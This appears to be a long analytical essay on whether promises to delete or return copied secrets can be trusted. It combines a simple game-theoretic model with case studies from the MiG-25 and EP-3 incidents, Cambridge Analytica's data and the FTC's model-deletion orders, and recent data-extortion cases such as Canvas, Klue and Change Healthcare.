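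Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues against Schelling that states generally avoid tying their hands because they want to stay free to avoid the wrong war. His argument concerns promises and threats to fight, which can be ruinous to carry out. Destroying a file is much less harmful to the party that promised it, so B might accept a binding penalty more readily. If B refuses even a modest penalty, A could reasonably suspect that B wants to stay free to break the promise.

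### Copies that B doesn't control

B may also be unable to comply, even if it wants to. An officer may have photographed some pages to work on at home, a contractor's backup system may have saved the scans overnight, or C may have a spy in B's navy. B's minister can be sincere and have every incentive to keep his word, yet not know that a copy survives.

The risk that someone kept a private copy grows with the number of people who handled the file. If twenty people handled it, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of keeping one, the chance of at least one copy is about 33 per cent. A larger penalty could make B search harder before it reports that the scans are gone, but B can't retrieve a copy it doesn't know about.

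A heavy penalty could even do harm by discouraging B from admitting a mistake. Suppose B reports in good faith that it has destroyed everything, and a year later an archivist finds a scan in a cupboard. Telling A would bring the penalty L for certain, while staying silent would bring it only if A found out. A would do better to promise in advance not to punish B for any remaining copy that B reports voluntarily, though A would then have to watch for copies that B kept deliberately and reported as discoveries only after it had finished using them.

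Schelling observes that no one can persuasively commit himself to forget. B can promise to reassign the officers who read the file, or to keep them away from planning patrols, but A would need a way to check that promise too.

### Does a reputation keep promises?

Many people would expect B to keep its word to protect its reputation. The political scientist Anne Sartori argued for this view in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). In her theory, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to persuade others with words in later disputes. States therefore have reason to be honest most of the time, so that others will believe them when it matters, and diplomacy can work even though bluffing is easy. Her statistical evidence from past disputes supported the theory.

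Daryl Press reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Calculating Credibility*, published the same year. He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. He found that they looked mainly at the other side's present power and interests. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials still took his threats seriously.

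Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered sceptics such as Press in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that studying crises misses much of reputation's effect, because states may never start crises with opponents whose records they respect. In their statistical analysis, countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. This seems a strong reply, although challengers may also have noticed the weaknesses that made those countries back down.

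Even if Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, that gives A little reassurance. They and Press mainly studied whether states stand firm, and other governments can usually see whether a state fought or backed down. Sartori's work on honesty is closer to B's case, but it too depends on others detecting the bluff, and a retained copy may never be discovered. If q is 0.05, a government that has broken ten such promises still has about a 60 per cent chance of a clean record. Extortion gangs, which may sell the same promise to one victim after another, can acquire a clean record in the same way.

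A known broken promise is more informative than a clean record. If A learns that B kept copies of someone else's files after promising to erase them, A knows something about how B behaves when B expects not to get caught. Without such evidence, A should probably do what the leaders in Press's cases did and ask what the file is worth to B now.

### What a judge changes

Rule 26(b)(5)(B), which requires American litigants to return, sequester or destroy privileged documents, puts them in much the same position as B. A lawyer could copy a privileged memo as easily as B could copy the radar file. In litigation, however, a judge can alter several terms of the condition.

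A court most obviously raises L, because a judge can sanction a litigant who disobeys, and the lawyer may also face professional discipline. The owner of the memo therefore doesn't need the power to punish anyone itself. A judge can also raise q by making people answer questions under oath or ordering them to produce records. Hearing both sides before deciding reduces f, because an honest litigant is less likely to suffer for someone else's leak.

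The judge can also reduce G, because much of a privileged memo's value lies in using it in the lawsuit, and the judge can refuse to admit it. Suppose this lowers G from 10 to 2 and leaves everything else in the example unchanged. The promise is then credible even if q is only 0.05, because the expected loss from cheating is 3.25, which is more than G.

The judge has less influence over V and δ. Two companies in a bitter lawsuit may never deal with each other again, but their lawyers may appear before the same judge for years and have their own futures to protect.

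None of this removes what the lawyer learned from reading the memo. If the memo gave the lowest sum the other side would accept to settle, she can return every copy and still hold out for that figure. The judge isn't present at the negotiations, and the lawyer's offer may look like ordinary hard bargaining.

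## Why a disclosure cannot be taken back

A lawyer who has read the other side's privileged memo can return it in a day, but she has to refrain from using it for as long as the dispute lasts. B's promise about the radar file is similar. B's clerks can scan 300 pages in an afternoon, and from then on B has A's secret, but B's duty not to use it or pass it on has no end date. If B honoured that duty for nineteen years and gave the scans to C in the twentieth, C would learn as much as if it had received them on the first day.

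Destroying every copy would remove most of this problem. But if B has only sealed the file, or has secretly kept a scan, it has to keep deciding whether to use the material.

In the previous section's model, B decided only once, on the day of the promise. If B can reconsider, the condition must also hold on every later day, including the day when the copy is most valuable to B. In the original example, B stood to lose 65 if A found out. Suppose the copy is worth 10 to B in ordinary years but 80 on the eve of a war with A. On the eve of war, B would use it even if A were certain to notice. If such a crisis has a 5 per cent chance of arising in any year, B has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through twenty years without one.

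A may finish its side of the bargain quickly, while B's promise has no end date. Once A has freed one of B's spies in return for the minister's promise, it has nothing left to withhold if B's next government opens the safe.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar difficulty in selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, but by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". An inventor who explains his process to a factory owner, hoping for a better price, has given away what he was selling. If he won't explain it, the factory owner may offer what inventions of that kind have been worth in the past.

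Arrow acknowledged that this would be no problem if the seller could keep enforceable rights over the use of the information. An inventor with a good patent can explain everything and sue anyone who copies him. But Arrow thought legal protection could only be partial. It's hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones, and anyone who puts it to productive use reveals some of it. Employees also take what they know to their next job. A has no patent protecting information about the gaps in its radar and can't sue B without B's consent, so its position is roughly that of an inventor without any protection.

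Arrow's argument applies only partly to secrets. He was asking how an economy should produce and distribute knowledge. Leaks have a benefit in that setting, because information that costs almost nothing to pass on does the most good when everyone has it. By contrast, A is safe only while B doesn't know where the gaps in A's radar are.

### The value of waiting

An owner that discloses material gives up the option of waiting to learn more about the recipient. Suppose B has never seen the radar file, and A is thinking of lending it so that the two coastguards can plan sea rescues together. Lending it gains A 10, but A also loses 50 if B turns out to be hostile, which A thinks has a probability of 0.15. Lending the file today is worth 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 2.5, which is better than never lending it. If A can first find out whether B's government is friendly, and lend only if it is, the expected gain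 is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 before subtracting any loss from the delay. A should therefore wait if that loss is less than the difference of 6.

Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the general argument in 1974, and the French economist Claude Henry published his own version the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it as wilderness. Preserving the area leaves both choices open. Developing it removes the option to preserve it, so the benefits of development have to cover that loss as well as the ordinary costs. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often. A would make this mistake if it sent the file because 2.5 is more than zero.

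If A could recall the file after discovering that B was hostile, and lost only 5 overall in that case, lending it today would be worth 8.5 − 0.15 × 5 = 7.75. Waiting would then be a mistake if the delay lost A more than 0.75. The main reason for A to wait is that it cannot undo the loan.

For waiting to be worthwhile, A must also learn something about B. If A's inquiries identify a hostile B only two times in three, and never mistake a friendly B for a hostile one, the value of waiting falls from 8.5 to 6.5. A hostile B that knows A is watching may behave like a friendly one until it has the file. If it always does, A ends up with 2.5 minus whatever it lost through the delay.

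Once B has read the file, A has lost this option with B. A may still have it with everyone else, and for any pages that B holds under seal and hasn't read.

### How material gets out after the promise

The minister's sincerity protects A against only some of the ways the contents of a surviving copy can get out. B's government may break the promise deliberately. A later government may decide that the promise doesn't bind it. State C may steal the file from B, whose archive may be less secure than A's, or an archivist may sell it. B's courts or parliament may order the ministry to produce it, and B's records law may forbid the ministry to destroy it. Officials may also miss a copy, as the Swiss government found after it had destroyed nuclear weapon designs in the Tinner case.

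Even if B finds and burns every page, its officers' memories and the derivatives remain.

Threatening B with a penalty most directly deters B from breaking the promise deliberately. It can also make B guard the file better against thieves and its own staff. It does little to stop a judge from ordering disclosure, and it cannot erase what people remember.

Small yearly risks of a leak add up. Suppose there are five copies, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in any year. The chance that all five stay secret for ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. Over thirty years it is about 78 per cent. If A will replace its radar in three years, the chance of a leak before then is only about 14 per cent.

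The risk depends a good deal on whether the copies leak independently. Five copies on one server would probably leak together, so the ten-year risk would be close to that of a single copy, just under 10 per cent.

If B destroys four of the five copies and honestly admits to keeping the fifth, it has helped A, because fewer copies can be stolen or leaked through carelessness. Destroying the other four doesn't help if the danger is B itself, since B's navy needs only one copy.

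### Two aircraft sent home in pieces

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, landed a MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. The MiG-25 was the most advanced Soviet fighter, and no Western expert had examined one up close. According to Facts on File's *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976), Belenko asked the Japanese to cover the plane with canvas because it contained military secrets. The next day Moscow protested Japan's refusal to hand over the plane and its pilot, and said it expected Japan to leave those secrets untouched. Japan replied that it needed the plane as evidence for an investigation and would return it afterward.

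Later that month the Japanese foreign minister, Zentaro Kosaka, repeated the promise in person to his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, in New York. An American telegram in *Japan* (1976), a Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library folder on the incident, describes the meeting. Gromyko complained that Japan had offered the plane as a prize to American militarists. He said his government had returned an American aircraft the day after it made an emergency landing in the Soviet Far East during the Vietnam War. He asked exactly when and how Japan would return the MiG. Kosaka said only that it would be soon and that Moscow would receive the details through diplomatic channels.

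Being vague gave the examiners time, and a Defense Intelligence Agency report of 24 September, also held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, describes how they used it. Japanese specialists had been supplying information since the landing, and an eleven-man American team began a hands-on inspection on 19 September. The team's plan for its first five days covered the radar, the data link and the equipment for telling friend from foe, as well as metal samples, X-rays, clay impressions and a recording of the engines running. The examiners found that the radar still used vacuum tubes and saw no sign that it could pick out targets flying below the plane. Belenko gave them information they couldn't easily have got from the airframe alone, including a speed limit at sea level of 640 knots, where the Americans had estimated 540.

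By 30 September, teams were working round the clock at Hyakuri air base, north-east of Tokyo, and the return was planned for mid-October. They expected to leave some questions open because answering them would have taken laboratory work that nobody planned to do. The deadline therefore limited what the examiners could learn, though they'd had most of a month.

In ADST's *A Very Japanese Arrangement to Dismantle a Soviet MIG-25* (2018), Nicholas Platt, the American diplomat who handled Belenko's transfer, explained how Japan had justified taking the plane apart. By his account, Japanese officials falsely told the Soviets that the MiG had damaged its landing gear and couldn't fly home. They said they would have to dismantle it for shipping and lacked the expertise, so they would hire a contractor, which turned out to be the US Air Force. (Platt remembered the base as Chitose, but the papers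 from 1976 place the work at Hyakuri.) Preparing the plane for return thus also provided a chance to examine it.

Japan's prime minister, Takeo Miki, was more open about this. He told a parliamentary committee that it was natural for Japan to examine the plane completely, according to a news report of 1 October held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

The MiG went back to the Soviet Union by ship that November. It filled 30 crates, according to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Military Identity Document*, and Platt recalled that some had plexiglas windows showing the contents. Kosaka had kept his promise, but it covered only the first of the four duties. The Americans kept their measurements and metal samples, and they also had Belenko, whom the CIA and others debriefed for months.

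Moscow got back the MiG-25 that a defecting pilot had taken, but it still had to change the design. The National Interest's *Russian Pilot Defected with MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet* describes how Soviet engineers developed a version with a different radar and an additional type of missile. A would be doing much the same if it moved its radar stations.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3, a navy surveillance plane, over the South China Sea, and the EP-3's pilot managed to land at a Chinese air base on Hainan Island. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. It agreed to return the plane only in pieces, so technicians from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, removed the wings, tail and engines and flew everything to Georgia that summer.

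The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China in 2001* (2017) describes how the crew tried to destroy what was on board. They had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, but only one of them had ever done an in-flight emergency destruction drill. They had no shredder, so they tore up papers by hand. The fire axe was too blunt to damage the equipment much, so they stamped on laptops and bashed them against a desk. They threw some codebooks and encryption keys out of a hatch, but others stayed on the plane, along with computers for processing intercepted signals and a tape of Chinese naval communications in both encrypted and decrypted form. The tape could have helped China work out how the Americans were reading its messages.

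A team from the navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, then tried to work out what China had learned. The crew had no complete inventory, so the United States didn't know exactly what China had seen. The team's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* therefore assumes the worst case, that China fully exploited everything that might have survived. On that basis, the team rated the damage to American codes and encryption equipment as low and the damage to tactical signals intelligence against China as medium, meaning that the United States could recover with a concerted effort.

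Those ratings describe how well the United States could recover, not whether China would forget anything. The rating for codes was low largely because of good design. American cryptographers assume that an enemy will capture their machines, so they make secrecy depend on a key that normally changes every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the Americans had replaced every key except a worldwide one for GPS, which had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks to replace.

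The Americans had relied on their intelligence-gathering crews to protect or destroy sensitive material in time. If China now changed how it communicated, the NSA would have to find new ways of listening. After China made an earlier change in the 1980s, the agency took months to restore its coverage, which was still incomplete in 2001.

The investigators had seen no such change by July 2001, but they warned that it might take years to judge what China had done with its discoveries. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that officials realised the full extent of the loss only in late 2008, when the NSA picked up signs that China was reading American naval communications. The Intercept points out that Hersh didn't explain why anyone connected this with the EP-3. The episode shows how hard it can be for an owner to trace a later setback to a particular disclosure.

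### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook accepted a promise of deletion without physical evidence that the data had been destroyed. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data from Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher whose quiz app collected details about the people who installed it and their friends. Passing the data on broke Facebook's rules. After *The Guardian* reported this in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certified that they had.

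In March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that copies of the data still existed. *Times* journalists had viewed some of the raw data, and a former Cambridge Analytica employee told them he had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes of it on the company's servers. The company maintained that it had deleted everything. Facebook later estimated that the data might have covered as many as 87 million people.

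Facebook could punish the company by banning it from the platform, as it did in March 2018. Until then, however, it had done little that was likely to uncover a copy. In the earlier model's terms, L was substantial and q was small.

Even if Cambridge Analytica had deleted all the data, it would still have had the models it had built with that data to predict people's personalities. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered the company to delete the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came from it, even in part. By then Cambridge Analytica had shut down and filed for bankruptcy, so the order probably mattered more as a precedent than as a way to get the models destroyed.

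In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend credits the FTC with inventing model deletion in this case and notes that the agency has used it regularly since. He sees its appeal, since a company that keeps its model can go on profiting from data it no longer has. But he objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, which would require a company to destroy a model trained on a million documents if one of them was unlawful, even if that document had contributed nothing and the company hadn't known about it.

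American courts can make wrongdoers give up their gains, a remedy called disgorgement, but they normally require that the gains come from the wrong and that the amount be proportionate. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC's wording contains neither safeguard, and that no court had yet ruled on the remedy. He worries that someone with a small claim could use it to threaten a company's most valuable asset. He wants judges to consider how culpable the defendant was, how much ordering or refusing deletion would hurt each side and third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

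That seems right for most disputes about data, but secrets need more care. A's 300 pages would add almost nothing to the general abilities of a large AI model, but if the model could recite them, A would be about as badly off as if the model's users had the file. A judge could account for this under Wilf-Townsend's approach if she considered the harm the file could do through the model as well as the file's share of the model's value. Her order would still not remove what a second model had already learned by training on the first one's outputs, a technique called distillation.

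### Putting off the irreversible step

An owner who still controls the material can delay the irreversible step or divide it into smaller ones. Suppose A still hasn't lent B the radar file for the joint rescue service. In a *staged exchange*, A could lend it in ten sections, and B could answer each one with a section on its own radar. Each section brings A a gain of 1 and, if B is hostile, a loss of 5. If a hostile B reveals its hostility after the first section, A's net loss is 4 instead of 40, and the arrangement is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 4 = 7.9, close to the 8.5 that A would get if it knew B's intentions beforehand. If A takes three sections to notice, the value falls to 6.7. If B behaves well until it has all ten, the value is 2.5, the same as if A had lent the whole file at once.

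Handing over the material in sections is more promising than having B return a stolen file in batches, because B can't copy pages it hasn't received. But it takes longer, and in the meantime the coastguards have to plan rescues with information about only part of the coast. The sections are also unlikely to be equally sensitive. If A starts with the least sensitive ones, it learns only how B treats those, and a patient B will wait for the sensitive ones. If A starts with the sensitive ones, B may be able to guess much of the rest.

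*Inspection in place* would let B's planners read the file in a supervised room at A's ministry and leave without it. American courts use this method for software source code in patent cases. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the other side's experts read the code on a computer with no network connection and may ask for printouts of limited portions.

If the supervision works, B has no copy that C could steal or a later government could find. But B's planners can still remember what they read, and the position of the widest gap is easy to remember. The method is also inconvenient for B, whose people have to travel whenever they have a new question. A can see which pages interest them, and they can't be sure that A has shown them the whole file.

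A's third option is *partial disclosure*, in which A keeps the file and answers B's questions from it. During a rescue, B's coastguard needs to know whether A's radar can detect a particular boat, but not where the radar stations are. A would have to keep someone on duty to answer, and B would have to trust the answers.

B can also work out the secret by combining answers. Suppose the coast consists of 128 one-kilometre stretches and the radar misses only one. If B may ask whether the gap lies within any group of stretches it names, it can find the gap with seven questions, because each answer can halve the number of possibilities. To prevent this, A would have to restrict B's questions and keep track of what its own earlier answers had revealed.

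## What happens when victims pay for stolen data to be deleted

An owner can lend material in sections only while it controls that material. Once someone else has copied it, the owner can do little except bargain for a promise to delete it. Criminals sell such promises every week, and so many victims have bought them that data extortion is now the largest source of evidence on deletion promises between parties who distrust each other.

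Usually the victim pays first, often in Bitcoin, and the thieves promise to delete the data they copied and not to publish it. Many gangs also encrypt the victim's files and sell the key that unlocks them. This combination, which security firms call *double extortion*, became common after 2019.

Some gangs steal data without encrypting it, so a victim who pays gets only a promise that the data will be deleted. A group called Kairos took more than 1.6 million files from an American local government and, as far as investigators can tell, encrypted none of them. SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026) reports that the group asked for $3 million, negotiated for 28 days and accepted $1 million, which the victim paid on 13 June 2025.

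That payment kept little secret. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) describes how a researcher reconstructed the deal from a leaked negotiation transcript and the Bitcoin trail. File names in the samples Kairos sent as proof point to Union County, Ohio, although neither side has confirmed this. The county reported an attack in May 2025 and later notified 45,487 people that thieves had taken data including Social Security numbers and fingerprints. If the county was the victim, it paid to keep the files off the internet but still had to tell everyone affected that criminals had them.

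### Canvas

In late April 2026, the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into Canvas, which schools and universities use to manage coursework, marks and messages. The Hacker News' *Instructure Reaches Ransom Agreement with ShinyHunters to Stop 3.65TB Canvas Leak* (2026) reports that the group stole about 275 million records from nearly 9,000 organisations. On 7 May the group replaced the login pages of roughly 330 institutions with extortion messages and set a deadline of 12 May.

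Instructure, which owns Canvas, announced a deal with the hackers the day before the deadline. According to Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026), the hackers had returned the data and supplied "shred logs", records from a program that overwrites files. The agreement covered all of Instructure's customers, and the hackers had told the company that they wouldn't extort any of them.

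SAN's *‘Agreement’ with hackers resolves data breach on Canvas learning platform* reports that the company also said there is "never complete certainty when dealing with cyber criminals", but ShinyHunters told TechCrunch that the data was "deleted, gone". Neither side would say whether the company had paid, but a ransomware negotiator quoted in iTnews' *Canvas' parent company reaches agreement with hacking group behind breach* thought it fair to conclude that it had.

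Instructure still had its own copy of the data, so the return was useful mainly as evidence of what the hackers had taken. The shred logs were weaker evidence of deletion than they sound, because whoever holds the stolen data produces the log, and at best it shows that someone overwrote one copy on one machine.

A day after Instructure's statement, Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice* (2026) said that the company "has confirmed the actor's destruction of all copies". Instructure had said only that it had received digital confirmation. A student in Utah could therefore have relied on a firmer assurance than Instructure had given.

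The FBI's *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public warning issued on 15 May, cautions that the group could sell the stolen data to other criminals or use it to impersonate teachers and financial aid offices. It advises people not to pay anyone who contacts them claiming to have their data. The notice doesn't mention the deal or name Canvas, though Cluley (2026), in *FBI warns students and staff that ShinyHunters may come knocking*, thought the company's identity was obvious. The FBI offered no evidence that ShinyHunters had kept a copy, but it evidently thought students still had reason to worry.

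The FBI also noted that extortionists often claim to have embarrassing photographs that don't exist. A student who receives a threat signed "ShinyHunters" next year won't know whether the group kept her data, sold it, or had nothing to do with the message. Even an apparent breach of the promise may therefore be hard to attribute to the group that made it.

### Klue

The next month, a second set of thieves complicated another deletion. Klue is a Canadian company whose software connects to its customers' sales records to help sales teams study their competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an intruder planted code in its systems on 11 June and collected the credentials for those connections. A new group called Icarus then used them to copy the customers' data.

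Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, kept a public log of what followed. On 16 June its staff received emails giving them 48 hours to respond. By 19 June Icarus had listed Klue on its website, describing the data as "borrowed - not stolen". It invited Klue to settle on behalf of everyone and told individual customers to contact it if Klue refused. On 22 June Icarus published data from Huntress and several other companies. Two days later, Huntress reported that a separate party claimed to have data from the same theft.

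On 25 June Klue told customers that Icarus said it was "taking steps to delete the data", and that there were signs it was doing so. Cyber Daily's *Klue hackers begin deleting data, but new threat actor risks derailing negotiations* (2026) inferred that Klue and Icarus had reached an agreement. Klue's summary of the investigation doesn't mention an agreement or a deletion. A second group alleged that Klue had paid, but TechCrunch couldn't verify this.

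That group named 195 companies and demanded money from them. Icarus said the group had exploited a mistake by Icarus's operator and obtained only samples from some of the customers, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. Icarus also asked Klue to tell customers not to pay the group. Klue was relying on the first thief to say how much the second had stolen, and Icarus had reason to understate the amount, since its own promise was worth less if someone else had the full set. In August, Xakep's *Украденные токены и двойное вымогательство* (2026) reported that it had proved impossible to establish who held the complete data.

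Icarus may have been deleting the data in good faith, but Huntress's data was already public, and Icarus could not delete the other group's copy. The danger that state C will steal A's radar file from B's archive is similar. In Klue's case, that kind of danger became real in less than two weeks.

Klue suggested that customers ask the second group for a random sample. This is good advice, because a group with only a fifth of a company's records could seem convincing by showing files it chose itself. If the company picked five records at random, the group would have all five only about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). But such a test can only show that someone has the data, and ShinyHunters and Icarus had no comparable way to show that they no longer had it.

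ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (2026) describes a group calling itself Ransom Busters, which offers to break into extortionists' servers and delete a victim's data for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers suspect that the original attackers or their associates run it. A victim who pays the group would find its promise no easier to check than the extortionists' own promise to delete the data.

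### The earlier record

Negotiators were warning about broken deletion promises well before these cases. *Don't pay ransom on the promise your data will be deleted* (Dissent, 2020) reproduces a list of examples from Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims. The Sodinokibi gang had returned weeks after victims paid and threatened to post the same data. Netwalker and Mespinoza had posted data belonging to companies that had paid. Conti had shown victims fake files as proof of deletion. Coveware told clients to assume that thieves would keep, trade or sell the data, and that several people might have made copies.

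A victim that pays one criminal group can face a second demand if someone else holds the data. This happened to Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, after an attack in February 2024. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom, as chief executive Andrew Witty confirmed to a Senate committee that May. The money went to BlackCat, a gang that supplied software to *affiliates*, who carried out the break-ins and took a share of the proceeds. One affiliate complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat had kept his share and that he still had the data. BlackCat shut down, and in April another group, RansomHub, posted samples of the data and demanded a further payment.

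UnitedHealth paid people who didn't control every copy of the stolen data. They were also about to close their business, so they had little future income to protect by keeping a promise to delete it. UnitedHealth later estimated that the theft affected about 190 million people.

Police obtained better evidence the same month, when Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active gangs, and found data from victims who had paid. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they identified as LockBit's administrator, and alleged that he had kept such data after falsely promising to delete it.

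Most known cases of broken promises came to light because the thieves revealed that they had kept the data. In LockBit's case, investigators searched the group's own archive, which victims can almost never do, and found data from victims who had paid. Until then, some of those victims might reasonably have said that their deal had worked. The investigators didn't say what share of paying victims they found there, so the discovery proves that LockBit broke promises but not how often.

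PowerSchool, which makes software for student records, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the hackers deleting the data. In May 2025, school districts in Canada and the United States began receiving demands based on data from the same theft. PowerSchool acknowledged there had always been a risk that the thieves would keep the data despite their assurances. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old Massachusetts student, pleaded guilty to the attack, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

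PowerSchool paid, but the new demands went to its customers. The same could happen to schools that use Instructure's Canvas. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in TechTarget's *Instructure cyberattack reignites ransom payment debate*, warned that nobody could trust a criminal group not to extort the schools after it settled with Instructure.

### Victims can test a key but not a deletion

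Extortionists often deliver what victims pay for. Joe Hoosech, who leads incident response at the insurer Cowbell, explained in IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?* that the next victim is less likely to pay if word gets out that a gang's decryption keys don't work or that it leaks data after payment.

Anna Cartwright and Edward Cartwright examined this argument in *Ransomware and Reputation* (2019), a game-theoretic paper about gangs that encrypt files. They found that always returning the files is sometimes, but not always, a criminal's best strategy. Much depends on whether victims can tell one gang's software from another's, since a gang gains little from honesty if victims confuse it with gangs that cheat.

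Gangs can build this kind of reputation with decryption keys because victims can test them. Before paying, a victim can ask the gang to unlock a few files. Afterward, it can run the gang's decryption tool on an isolated computer and learn within days how many files it restores. Hoosech told IT Brew that in roughly a quarter of cases the tool fails to recover everything, even after the gang has shown that it works. The victim, its insurer and its negotiator all see the failure, and the negotiator may be advising another of the gang's victims the following week.

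Victims who pay for deletion cannot confirm that it happened. Eric Taylor, who runs a firm that helps smaller businesses recover from attacks, described a company that paid a gang and later found its files on the gang's website, together with the list of files the gang had supposedly deleted. The company found out because the gang published the files. If the gang had sold them quietly, it could have kept the money without damaging its reputation.

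Reputation therefore gives a gang some reason not to publish the data, since other victims may see the leak, but much less reason to erase it. Storing the files costs very little, and the gang may be able to sell them later. Even when a gang visibly breaks its promise, its reputation doesn't always suffer, because victims rarely want to publicize what happened. Dissent thought it was a shame that Coveware and other experts hadn't immediately named the criminals who broke their word, since later victims might then have refused to pay.

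A gang also can't promise on behalf of everyone involved. Some gangs buy access to a network from an *initial access broker*, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. Taylor has seen brokers still inside a company's systems after the company had paid the gang.

*Double-Sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (2023), by Tom Meurs, Edward Cartwright and Anna Cartwright, models the stage before payment as a signalling game. Only the attacker knows whether it copied the data, and only the victim knows how much a leak would hurt. The attacker can try to convince the victim that the theft took place.

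An attacker can demand more money by sending samples of the stolen data. Suppose a company would pay 50 for a promise to delete its files from someone who has them, and nothing to a bluffer. If it thinks half of all such claims are bluffs, it won't pay more than 25. An attacker who sends genuine samples can ask for 50, because a bluffer has none to send.

A gang earns less when it doesn't know how much each victim would pay. Suppose half of its victims would pay 50 and the rest only 10, and the gang can't tell them apart. It earns an average of 25 per victim by asking everyone for 50 and only 10 by asking everyone for 10, so it asks for 50 and half the victims don't pay. If it knew what each victim would pay, it could ask for that amount and average 30. Andrew von Ramin Mapp, of the forensics firm Cyber Centaurs, advised IT Brew's readers to keep their insurance policies off the network because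 gangs use them to set the price.

An attacker can show that it has the data by sending the victim a sample before payment. After payment, a shred log can't confirm that the attacker deleted the data, because an attacker who kept a copy can send the same log as one who didn't.

### What the surveys count

Proofpoint, a security company, found in a July survey that 54 per cent of organisations had paid a ransom in the past year, according to IT Brew. It's much harder to survey whether the thieves kept their promises.

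Hoosech estimates that 75 to 80 per cent of organisations that pay get their data decrypted and not leaked. TechTarget cites a survey by the security company CrowdStrike in which 93 per cent of victims who paid still had data stolen and 83 per cent were attacked again. The two sets of figures cover different events, so they do not necessarily conflict.

Hoosech was giving a practitioner's impression of how cases end, and his figure of 20 to 25 per cent for those that end badly combines inadequate decryption keys with leaks. He also says that keys fall short in about a quarter of cases, which could explain nearly all of the bad outcomes and would mean that very few were leaks. Leaks after payment may be rare among his clients, or they may tend to happen after he has closed the case.

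CrowdStrike's figure of 93 per cent for paying victims who had data stolen is hard to interpret, because double extortionists normally steal the data before they ask for money. A victim could be counted in that figure even if the gang deleted everything after being paid. The 83 per cent who were attacked again includes victims of new attacks, possibly by a different gang, as well as repeat demands. That figure is also hard to assess without a comparison with victims who refused to pay. IT Brew reports that 78 per cent of organisations in CrowdStrike's 2025 survey of 1,100 IT and security leaders had suffered a ransomware attack in a single year. When attacks are that common, many organisations would be attacked again whether or not they had paid.

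Both figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, which doesn't make them wrong but does mean they aren't neutral audits. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so alarming figures help its business. Cowbell insures companies against attacks and may have to decide whether paying is worthwhile.

Surveys of victims miss copies that the victims don't know about. If a gang secretly keeps the data of all 200 victims who paid it, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered within a year, about 180 victims would report after a year that the gang had kept its promise.

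### What an unreliable promise is worth

A victim may still have good reason to pay, because even a promise that thieves often break can greatly reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose a leak would cost the victim 100, and payment would cut the chance of a leak from 0.9 to 0.4. The expected loss falls from 90 to 40, so the promise is worth up to 50. If the gang asks for 30, the victim is better off by 20 on average, even though four in ten victims who pay will still have their data leaked.

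The result depends on both probabilities. If the gang publishes the data of only 60 per cent of those who refuse, the promise is worth 20 and a price of 30 is too high. The same is true if the real chance of a leak after payment is 0.7 because some of the data has been sold to buyers who never go public. A victim who relied on the gang's visible record would miss these sales and overpay.

The victim also should not count costs that the theft has already caused. If 60 of the 100 goes on lawyers, new security and notifying people, whatever the thieves do next, a leak would add only 40, and the promise is then worth 20.

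A victim can also pay for a promise without relying on it. Suppose precautions such as changing passwords and warning customers about fraud cost 5 and reduce the cost of a leak from 100 to 60. They reduce the average loss from a leak by 36 if the victim doesn't pay and by 16 if it does, so the victim should take them either way. Skipping them would make sense only if the chance of a leak were below one in eight. After taking them, though, the victim should pay no more than 30 for the promise, because a leak would do less harm.

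Law enforcement agencies object that these payments fund further crime. In a statement quoted by SAN, the FBI argues that paying "encourages perpetrators to target more victims" and draws others into this kind of crime. In the example, the victim gains 20 by paying 30. If that 30 finances attacks that cost other people more than 20, the payment does more harm than good, but the victim has little reason to consider this.

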